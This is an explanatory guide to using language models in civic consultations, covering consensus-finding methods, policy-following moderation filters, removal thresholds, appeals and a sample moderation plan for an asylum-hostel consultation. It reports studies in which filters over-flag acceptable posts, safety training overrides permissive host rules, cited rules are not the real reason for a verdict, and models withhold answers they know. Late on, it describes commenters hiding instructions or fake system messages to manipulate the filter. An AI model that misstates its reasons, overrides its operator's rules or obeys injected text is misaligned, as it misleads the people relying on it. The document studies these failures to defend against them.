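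An average weight of 0.36 doesn't guarantee the minority any weight in a particular group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In its example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable and slightly more than half prefer the insulting one, the Schulze method selects it.

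They propose that every group should have a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if

share of the drafts that all its members prefer to the statement > 1 − group's share of participants

For example, a group of 30 percent can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70 percent of the drafts to it. Any group larger than 1 percent could block the insulting statement, because its members would prefer the other 99 drafts. In a group of five with 16 drafts, a lone dissenter could block the three drafts she likes least. The tool can find a statement that survives these vetoes, or comes close, by having randomly chosen participants remove the draft they like least, one after another, until one draft remains.

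This would protect the opponents of the hostel from the worst drafts, but it wouldn't get their opinion into the winning draft. As 5 percent of participants, they could block a statement only if they all preferred more than 95 percent of the drafts to it. If nearly every draft praises the hostel, they have nothing better to choose. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to participants. Their experiments used preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so they can't show whether real dissenters would find the results fairer.

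The Habermas Machine does little to ensure that its drafts vary. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, written by its developers, says that the system only avoided suggesting exactly the same draft more than once. Participants could therefore hold a fair vote on drafts that all ignore the same opinion. The paper also warns that the machine's predictions of how participants would rank drafts may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers preferences instead of asking for them. Because participants rank only the finalists, they would never find out that a bad prediction had eliminated a draft they would have liked.

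The developers worry that statements for large groups could become short and bland. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the tables' statements in stages. This process could remove the opponents' opinion at the first stage. If the city assigned residents at random, about 60 tables would have no opponent of the hostel, 32 would have one and eight two or more. Opponents would be outnumbered at nearly every table, and the later stages would start from what the tables had agreed. The developers point out that participants could inspect the statements at every stage, so an opponent could at least see where the opinion disappeared.

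*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, Habermas doesn't say that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". But the machine selects statements by predicted preference, so it will describe a disagreement only if enough participants prefer a statement that does so.

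### Group-informed consensus in Polis

Polis looks for common ground among statements that participants wrote themselves. It scores each statement for "group-informed consensus". For each group of people who voted alike, it calculates

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added numbers keep a statement with only a few votes from getting an extreme score. Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 20 people, and everyone votes on three statements.

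| Agrees in the group of 100 | Agrees in the group of 20 | Total agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.446 |
| 60 | 16 | 76 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 18 | 23 | 0.051 |

The first statement's score is 91/102 × 11/22. The second statement ranks higher despite having 24 fewer supporters, because most people in both groups agree with it. A simple vote count would have ranked the first statement higher, although only half of the smaller group supports it. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates therefore protects the smaller group from being outvoted.

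The rule also gives low scores to statements that only the smaller group believes. Nine in ten of its members support the third statement, but the statement scores only a fifth of the 0.25 (1/2 × 1/2) that one without any votes would get. Beliefs held only by the larger group score just as poorly. A statement that all 100 of its members supported and none of the other 20 did would score 0.045. However, officials are likely to know what the larger group thinks already.

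The reply to this criticism is that Polis reports more than consensus. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) explain that the automatic report also highlights the statements that best show how each group differs from the rest. A statement such as "The hostel is killing trade on our street" could have almost no chance of making the consensus list and still appear near the top of the opponents' list. If the council receives only a page headed "What we agree on", that opinion is lost because the city left out the opponents' list.

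This reply works only if the opponents form a group. Polis sorts people by their votes on all the statements, so residents who oppose the hostel but agree with their neighbours about parking, rents and policing may end up in the larger group. They would have no list of their own, and the consensus score would count them as a few disagreements among many agreements. The veto that Chooi and colleagues propose doesn't depend on this sorting, because it applies to any set of participants who share a preference. Neither method can help an opinion if the only statement expressing it was rejected by the host during moderation.

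Someone still has to write up the Polis results, which Small and colleagues say takes dozens of hours per conversation. They tested whether Anthropic's Claude could help, using a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve their area. Claude sorted the comments into topics that matched what the researchers expected from their own analysis. The model could read only a limited amount of text at once, so they gave it the comments in batches and then merged the topics.

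Splitting a conversation into batches makes it easier to lose a rare opinion. If ten comments raise the same concern and the tool uses 20 batches, most batches will contain none of them and few will contain more than one, so the model may never identify the concern as a topic. Current models can read far more text at once, so batches are less necessary. But the models in DeliberationBank read up to 1,000 opinions together and still represented minority opinions worse. Small and colleagues want people to review the topics and be able to correct them. Polis participants could also help by voting on a model's sentences as they vote on each other's.

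### Giving each large group a statement of its own

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces a set of statements, called a slate, instead of a single text. The statements may contradict each other. The method combines a language model with a guarantee from voting theory. If there are n participants and k statements, any group of at least n/k people with similar opinions can expect the slate to represent it.

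More precisely, the method matches each statement with an equal share of the participants. With n participants and k statements, the slate breaks the promise if some group of at least n/k people would all give another possible statement a certain rating or higher, but all rate their matched statements below that level. With 1,000 residents and five statements, the promise covers only groups of at least 200. The 50 opponents of the hostel would be covered only if the slate had at least 20 statements.

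After participants complete a survey, the model predicts how each of them would rate any statement. Software then looks for people with similar opinions, and the model drafts statements that they could all accept. If there are 100 participants and five places on the slate, the process compares drafts by the predicted rating of each draft's twentieth-strongest supporter and keeps the one with the highest rating. It then sets aside that draft's 20 strongest supporters and chooses the next statement using only the remaining participants. This prevents a large majority from filling every place and leaving a sizeable minority with none.

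The mathematical guarantee assumes perfect predictions and drafts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model's predictions were off by 0.93 on average. When two ratings differed, it predicted which was higher 87 percent of the time. Fish and colleagues therefore suggest that, when the stakes are high, participants should also vote on each other's statements. If those votes show that the slate fails to represent a large enough group, the host shouldn't adopt it.

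The researchers piloted the method in August 2024 with 100 Americans who wrote about abortion. Three of the five resulting statements supported abortion rights, and one opposed abortion, possibly with exceptions. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

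A much simpler approach did nearly as well. The researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked it for five representative statements. 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings, and three rated theirs below "well". One of the five statements called for criminalising abortion in all cases, a view missing from the more elaborate method's slate. Five people said that this statement captured their view exceptionally, and all five gave a lower rating to their match on the elaborate method's slate. The promise applies only to groups of at least 20 people, so leaving out this statement didn't break it. But the promise covers every possible statement, and the researchers checked the elaborate method's slate only against the simple prompt's statements, so they can't be certain that the slate met it. The simple prompt happened to produce a statement of a rarer opinion,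 but there is no guarantee that it would do so again.

Even when an opinion gets a statement, the host has to decide how much space to give it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) describe a group of ten people in which nine hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. They argue that two statements of equal length would be highly misleading, so their version of the method gives the majority opinion nine-tenths of the words. In a 400-word report on the hostel, the 50 opponents would get about 20 words, enough to say that the hostel is hurting trade and they want it closed.

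Boehmer and colleagues produced a slate of statements from comments by 41 participants in the Bowling Green conversation, with a limit of 164 words, or four per person. On a scale from 1 to 6 for how well it represented people, the slate scored 3.54, compared with 3.06 for the output of a single prompt containing all the comments and 2.54 for the output of a prompt that named only the subject. GPT-4o gave these scores under separate instructions, but it had also helped write the statements, and no participant rated them, so the test is weak evidence that people would feel better represented.

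Giving opinions space in proportion to their support is fair when readers want to know how many people hold each one. It works less well for arguments and facts. If one resident in 1,000 reports that the hostel's fire escape is blocked, a 400-word report that divides its space proportionally would give that fact less than half a word. A city could give opinions proportional space and list each distinct argument separately, however few people made it.

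### Whether safety training adds to the loss

Developers train models to be cautious about sensitive subjects, so summaries could lose more minority opinions in a consultation on migrants than in one on parking. None of these studies compares the same model with and without its safety training, so they don't show how much of the loss, if any, that training causes.

There is limited evidence that safety training affects how models represent opinions. In early tests, Fish and colleagues found that some of the model's drafts took no position and only called abortion "a sensitive and controversial topic". Excessive caution is a plausible cause, but they didn't identify one. They added a check to remove such drafts, and it found none in the final pilot. Chooi and colleagues suggest drafting statements with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. They cite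 research in which base models seemed more politically moderate. But further training also teaches a model to follow instructions and please its users, so safety training may not be responsible for the difference. Zahraei and colleagues found that models sometimes withhold fairly accurate answers about public opinion. This suggests that a model could also leave out an opinion it has understood, although they tested survey questions and not summaries.

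DeliberationBank suggests that much of the loss of minority opinions comes from brevity rather than safety training, since any short text favours what many people said. One of its outliers was a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, a subject on which developers have no reason to make a model cautious. However, DeliberationBank excluded "extreme" questions, and the Habermas Machine study used questions that were unlikely to provoke offensive comments. Both studies therefore left out some of the material that safety training would probably affect most.

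A better test would use two sets of 1,000 comments, one about the hostel and the other about a bus timetable. Each set would have 950 people on one side and 50 on the other, and the comments would be similar in length and tone. If a model represented the hostel's opponents worse than the timetable's, and an otherwise identical version without safety training did not, the training would be the likely cause. Usually only the developer has both versions. The city can still compare results for the two subjects on the model it uses. If that model represents the hostel's opponents worse, the city will know to check summaries of contentious subjects more carefully, whatever the cause.

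## How can a host keep unpopular opinions in and abuse out?

Checking the summary is too late to save an opinion that a filter has already deleted. A host has to start with its rules, then decide what level of confidence to require before a filter acts, what to do with comments besides deleting them, and how participants can correct mistakes.

### Rules with examples from both sides

Rules should restrict how people treat each other without restricting the positions they take. A host can check a draft rule by writing examples from opposing sides of the debate, as in this table for the Harbour Street consultation.

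| Rule | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Don't describe people as less than human | "Migrants are subhuman." "The people who signed that petition are vermin." | "Immigration should stop." "We should take in twice as many refugees." |
| Don't threaten anyone or call for violence | "Let's burn down the hostel." "Smash the windows of every shop that wants it closed." | "Close it this week." "We'll fight the closure in every court." |
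| Don't publish private information | "The hostel's manager lives at 14 Elm Row." "The petition's organiser lives at 9 Mill Lane." | "The manager should resign." "The organiser is misleading people." |

If staff can think of forbidden examples from only one side, the rule is probably aimed at a position. "No anti-migrant comments" fails this test. Pairing examples from both sides also reminds moderators that a rule protects the people they disagree with. Rules that apply to both sides leave some unpleasant opinions up, and a host has to be ready to defend that to the people those opinions hurt.

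Participants may also accept rules about conduct more readily than rules about truth or reasoning. *Norm violations in online discourse* analysed users' reactions to eight kinds of violation on an online platform. Users agreed fairly well about removing breaches of civility but disagreed widely about breaches of epistemic norms, the norms for handling knowledge and evidence. A host would therefore do better to answer a false claim about crime near the hostel than to delete it.

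### Models that read the host's policy

Older filters use a built-in definition of toxicity, but some newer ones take the host's policy as input along with each comment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two downloadable models of this kind, which reason from a policy before they label a text. Most city consultations meet the conditions under which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models: the subject is nuanced, training examples are scarce, and explanations matter more than speed.

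In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow a policy they are given. They used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which they had labelled by hand under Bluesky's rules, and gave each model four versions of the policy. One version only briefly defined each violation, and the others added the reasons for the rules, detailed rules with exceptions, or both. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, which brought their decisions closer to the human labels.

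Even with the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, made many mistakes. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, it found 67 percent of all violations, and 55 percent of the posts it flagged broke the rules. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so both percentages are rough. Also, most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual or graphic content, which a housing consultation will seldom receive.

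Models built specifically for safety did worse. When Llama Guard 4 was given Bluesky's policy, only 16 percent of the random posts it flagged broke the rules, compared with 30 percent for the general-purpose model it was made from. The four general-purpose models in the main comparison flagged none of the posts from verified news organisations, universities, governments and charities. The posts they wrongly flagged must therefore have come from other users, many of whom presumably write less carefully than these institutions do.

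A policy can prevent some mistakes by listing exceptions before prohibitions. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a policy that distinguishes hate speech from merely offensive posts and normal ones. Of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, the model labelled 41 percent as hate speech when it had only this policy. A stronger model then analysed the first model's errors on 480 labelled posts and wrote ten extra rules. Each rule includes exceptions, which the filter checks first.

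On new posts, the error rate fell to 17 percent. For posts about refugees it fell from 24 percent to zero, but that was a change of only four posts out of 17. Many of the non-hateful posts were still offensive, so a host that bans insults would have removed some of them anyway. On a second dataset, where the filter had mainly missed veiled abuse, the extra rules raised the same error rate from 7 to 19 percent (from two posts to five out of 27). A host should therefore check whether its filter mostly flags acceptable posts or mostly misses abuse before adding rules. In the hostel consultation, the most useful exception might be "People may quote abuse in order to report it", placed before the rule about describing people as less than human.

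Models follow a policy less reliably when it is more permissive than their training. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) had two small models decide which posts to remove without any policy, then told them to remove only explicit dehumanisation. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 51 percent of its earlier removals and Mistral 7B reversed 73 percent. Some of the posts they first removed presumably broke the permissive policy too, so the models may have followed it better than these percentages suggest. Training the models on examples of the new policy helped Llama somewhat but made Mistral worse.

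Larger models also have trouble with permissive rules. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 models with four sets of rules. When GPT-4.1 applied rules for shopping reviews, which forbid insults, 72 percent of the comments it flagged broke the rules. Under rules for an esports chat, which allow most insults, only 51 percent did. The researchers suspect that safety training overrides the rules. But the share would probably have fallen anyway, because when fewer comments break the rules, more of the flagged ones are mistakes.

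Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that the model developer's instructions, which the host may never see, take priority over the host's policy. They also warn that communities may reword their rules to suit the software. A host can avoid that by keeping the public rules as they are and publishing the extra exceptions in a separate document.

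### How sure a filter has to be

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reads a policy and a piece of content and estimates the probability of a violation, rather than making a yes-or-no decision. The operator then applies a threshold to that probability. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to flag acceptable content and how harmful it is to miss a violation.

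Let p be the probability that a comment is abusive, meaning that it breaks the host's rules. Let C_wrong be the cost of a wrongful removal and C_miss the cost of missed abuse. Deleting the comment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_wrong. Publishing it has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Deleting is better when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_wrong

which is the same as

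p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The host only needs to decide how many times worse one error is than the other, without putting a monetary value on either. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed abusive comment, the host should delete a comment only when p, the probability that it is abusive, is above 2/3. If 100 comments are flagged and 55 of them are abusive, as with Gemini 3.5 on Bluesky, deleting them all causes 45 wrongful removals, which is as bad as missing 90 abusive comments. Publishing them all misses only 55, so a host with these priorities should not let that model delete everything it flags.

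Missing a credible threat is worse than wrongly removing a harmless comment. If it is twice as bad, the bar drops to 0.33, and if it is nine times as bad, to 0.1. At 0.1, up to nine in ten of the comments just above the bar are harmless, so the host should hide them and have somebody read them immediately.

The formula needs a real probability, and a filter's score may not be one. Llama's average confidence was 80 percent when it kept removals that Barreto and colleagues had told it to reconsider. To find out what a score of 0.8 means, staff can read a hundred comments that scored close to 0.8 and count the abusive ones. They should do this separately for each side of the debate, because the same score may correspond to a different share of abusive comments on each side.

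A third option is to hold a comment for a person to read, which takes staff time and delays the author. The table assumes penalties of 2 for a wrongful removal, 1 for missed abuse and 0.2 for holding a comment, and that the reviewer always decides correctly.

| Probability of abuse | Cost of deleting | Cost of publishing | Cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
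| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Publishing now has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.2, and deleting does only when p is above 0.9. Review therefore raises the threshold for automatic deletion from 0.67 to 0.9. Even if reviewers misjudge one comment in ten, holding a comment with p = 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.35, which is less than the loss from publishing or deleting it.

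The result depends heavily on how much delay matters. An hour's wait makes little difference in a three-month consultation but can make a comment useless in a live discussion. Once the penalty for holding a comment is 0.67 or more, holding is never the option with the lowest penalty. A live host has to rely on a human facilitator or accept more mistakes of one kind.

A host can protect rare arguments by sending more of everyone's comments to review, since losing the only comment that makes an argument is worse than losing one of fifty. The host could instead set a higher bar for removing rare opinions, but participants fear filters that apply different standards to different opinions, and an American city would probably break the law by using one.

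### Responses short of removal

The mildest response is for the tool to ask the author to reconsider before posting a comment. Katsaros and colleagues found in 2022 that Twitter users who received such prompts posted 6 percent fewer offensive messages. The effect is small, but a prompt silences nobody if authors can still post the comment unchanged.

The tool can also suggest new wording. Enríquez and colleagues recommend this as long as moderation doesn't suppress disagreement about substance. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, people who disagreed about gun control chatted in pairs. In some pairs, a language model offered one person more considerate versions of each message they drafted, and they could send, edit or ignore these. The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversations as better.

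The partners' ratings don't show whether the writers still sounded like themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, and their texts lost cultural detail. The suggestions in that study completed sentences rather than softening finished comments, but both replace the writer's phrases with ones to which the model gives a higher probability. The loss matters most for testimony. A host that offers rewording should show the original beside the suggestion, make keeping the original as easy as changing it, and, if the author agrees, use the original when writing the summary.

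A host can hide a comment behind a label such as "contains strong language" and let readers click to see it. This keeps the opinion available, but fewer people will read it, and readers may think the host disapproves. A host can also briefly delay an angry reply to give its author time to withdraw it, but this slows down a lone dissenter who is answering many people.

Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 forums. The moderators treated violations as routine and described a process of "norm repair", in which a warning or temporary ban after a violation gives people a chance to do better. *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, a thesis that includes the interviews, adds that moderators cared less about the violation than about the intention behind it, and used warnings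 to find out what that intention was. They excluded people who repeatedly refused to change, because they saw them as acting in "bad faith".

Warning people first suits a deliberation, since someone who writes "subhuman" in anger may also have a complaint that the city needs to hear. But Heitmayer found that the moderators put excluding bad faith above equality, and a stubborn opponent of the hostel can easily seem to be acting in bad faith. A host can limit this risk by counting only repeated breaches of the same rule after a specific warning as bad faith, and not the repetition of an opinion. The interviews record what moderators say they do, so they don't show how often a warning works. A warning is also the wrong response to a threat or to publishing someone's address, because it lets the first offence pass.

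The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 chatbot responses. They rated flat refusals worst. Refusals with an explanation did better, particularly for transparency. Among responses that gave less than full help, partial answers did best, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

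Hosts should be careful about copying partial answers, the most popular style in this study, because they were deliberately vague and did not admit to holding anything back. A deliberation tool would be doing the same if it published a diluted comment without telling its author. People might be satisfied with that until they found out. An honest version would ask the author first, then publish the acceptable part and mark the cut, as in "Immigration should stop [insult removed]". Where that isn't possible, a plain explanation is better than a vague answer, even if people like it less.

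### Reasons, appeals and a public log

An author needs to know which words broke which rule, and several filters can draft this explanation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a reasoning mode that applies the host's policy and cites the categories a text violates. In Badhe and Tiwari's main test, the filter cited a rule for nearly every decision.

However, the rule a model cites may not be why it flagged the comment. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a policy, deleted only the rule each text broke and ran the models again. The verdict should then change to "safe". With the small model Qwen3-4B, it changed for 64 percent of texts, or 82 percent when the model reasoned step by step. With DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to follow supplied policies, it changed for only 36 percent. Reordering the rules also altered some verdicts, with Qwen3-4B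 giving consistent ones about 80 percent of the time, or 89 percent with reasoning.

A city can run both checks in an afternoon before it opens a consultation. It should also run the viewpoint-gap test on matched comments from the two sides. If a filter still flags swearing after staff delete the rule against it, the explanation the city planned to send to commenters would be false. The person who reviews the comment should write the reason instead.

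Someone other than the person who made the decision should review each appeal and answer it while the consultation is still open. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that authors notice and choose to contest. People who distrust the city may not appeal, and in the hostel consultation those could include both migrants and the hostel's opponents. Staff should therefore also re-read a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. They can then count the removals they reversed under each rule to see which rule needs rewriting.

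A public log lets outsiders do the same. Each entry would give the comment, the rule, whether software or a person made the decision, and the result of any appeal. The log has to cut threats and private addresses so that it doesn't put them back online, but keep the rest of the sentence. People could also use the log to display slurs on a city website. Showing the degrading words only on request would reduce the incentive to do this. Neumann and colleagues mention that some moderators want to keep their instructions secret so that people can't evade them. Secrecy may stop a few evasions, but it also keeps participants from finding out whether the rules favour one side.

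Participants can check summaries as well as removals. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool for meetings. Small groups record their conversations on their phones, and the software transcribes them and drafts an analysis while everyone is still in the room, so that people can challenge it. This catches misreadings that no outsider could detect. But if the whole room votes on corrections, the majority can outvote dissenters again. Each person should instead be able to add a missing point or correct the account of what they said without anyone else's agreement. Consultation Guru also points out that an accurate analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative.

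### When the host or an organised group abuses the system

People Powered, a nonprofit that supports participatory democracy, warns in *Best Practices for Platform Managers Using AI* that whoever sets a model's rules can dictate what people may say, and that the software will enforce those rules even if they are unjust. The guide recommends that AI flag comments, people make the final decision, and hosts monitor whose comments get flagged.

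Human review doesn't solve the problem if the reviewers work for the abuser. The city runs the Harbour Street hostel, so its staff have an interest in the result. They could ban "misinformation" and apply the ban only to the hostel's critics, or choose a friendly jury for a filter based on jury learning. They could also bias moderation unintentionally. People Powered notes that on platforms such as Decidim, hosts can train the moderation software on comments from their own site. If staff have been stricter with one side, the software will learn to be stricter with that side too.

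A host can make this kind of abuse harder by giving up some control. It can publish its rules before the first comment arrives, apply later changes only to new comments, and let someone outside the city hear appeals. It can also ask a known supporter and a known opponent to read a random sample of removals. These steps don't stop a government determined to cheat, but they leave evidence a journalist or a court can use.

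Lenient rules have the opposite weakness, since organised groups can exploit them. If every account gets one warning, a group with a hundred accounts can post a hundred insults and receive only warnings. A group can also report every comment from the other side, hoping that the software hides heavily reported comments. People Powered adds that an interest group could use AI to invent many believable participants.

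The remedies should also address conduct. Limiting how often each person can post prevents a few people from dominating, and Enríquez and colleagues list such limits among the features of platforms designed for deliberation. A reported comment should go into the review queue but never be hidden automatically. Warnings should apply to the person rather than the account, so the host has to know that each account belongs to one real person. Strict identity checks would exclude some people living in the hostel, so a city could hand out single-use codes there and mail them to other residents.

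Coordination isn't abuse in itself. If 300 residents send the same letter about the hostel, each has expressed an opinion, and the host should count all 300 while showing readers the text once. Three hundred letters from one person don't represent 300 opinions, and the host could use the codes to detect them.

A commenter may also hide an instruction to the filter inside a comment, such as an order to label it acceptable. Dong and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-V3.1. A fake system message barely lowered the model's score for applying the rules, from 0.60 to 0.58. But in a separate task, where the model had to name every violation in a text, telling it to play a role lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.42. When the trick works, the comment is published instead of held, so staff need to read some published comments as well as the held ones.

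### A moderation plan for a consultation on asylum housing

Suppose a European city will spend three months asking residents whether the Harbour Street hostel should stay open and where else the city could house asylum seekers. It expects 10,000 comments.

A month before opening, staff publish the three rules with their paired examples, plus a rule that comments must be about housing or the hostel. A shopkeeper who wants the hostel closed and a volunteer who works there each suggest examples staff had not considered. Staff allow swearing and criticism of the council, however rude. They put the exception for reporting abuse before the rule about describing people as less than human.

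Hosts can test the filter on 200 matched pairs of comments, delete one rule at a time to see whether the verdicts change, and read samples of comments with different scores. They can agree to treat a wrongful removal as twice as bad as missed abuse, except for threats and private addresses, where missed abuse counts as nine times as bad as a wrongful removal. They can publish these ratios with the rules.

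During the consultation, the filter scores each comment in the context of the question and any comment being replied to. Comments with a probability of abuse below 0.2 appear immediately. A person reviews the rest, usually in less than a working day. If the probability of a threat or a private address is above 0.1, the filter holds the comment and alerts the member of staff on duty, including at night.

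| Comment | What the city does |
|---|---|
| "Immigration should stop." | Publishes it |
| "Stop the fucking immigration, this policy is bullshit." | Asks once whether the author wants to edit it, then publishes whichever version the author chooses |
| "Immigration should stop, because these people are subhuman." | Holds it, tells the author which words break the rule and invites a new version |
| "A man on Harbour Street told me I was subhuman." | Publishes it under the exception for reporting abuse |
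| "The hostel's manager lives at 14 Elm Row." | Withholds it and warns the manager |
| "Immigration should stop. Let's burn down the Harbour Street hostel tonight." | Withholds it, calls the police and keeps a copy for them |
| "Residents born abroad should no longer vote in city elections." | Tells the author that it is off topic and where to propose other subjects |

An American city would need a different entry for the third comment, which it would probably have to publish.

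The formula would allow the filter to delete comments with a probability above 0.9, but the city decides that reading them is worth the effort. If the filter flags 415 of 10,000 comments, as in the earlier example, 180 are abusive and 235 are acceptable. Reading all 415 at three minutes each takes about 21 hours over three months. If reviewers misjudge one in ten, they wrongly remove about 24 acceptable comments, whereas the filter alone would have removed all 235. They also let through 18 abusive comments, in addition to the 20 that the filter missed. Other participants can report those.

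About six of the 24 wrongful removals express the minority opinion. That is 0.6 percent of the 980 acceptable comments expressing that opinion, slightly above the 0.5 percent maximum the city has promised for each side. Appeals or the weekly re-reading of removals would have to restore two of the six to keep the promise. An ombudsman from a neighbouring city hears the appeals within three working days, and the public log shows the running totals for both sides.

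When the consultation closes, a model drafts a one-page summary and a separate list of every distinct argument, with the number of people who made it. Staff send both to all 50 residents who opposed the hostel and to 50 randomly chosen supporters. Staff use a short survey to ask each person whether the summary represents their opinion fairly and whether the list leaves out any of their arguments. Staff add whatever is missing. If the opponents rate the summary clearly lower than the supporters do, staff rewrite it and ask again before it goes to the council.
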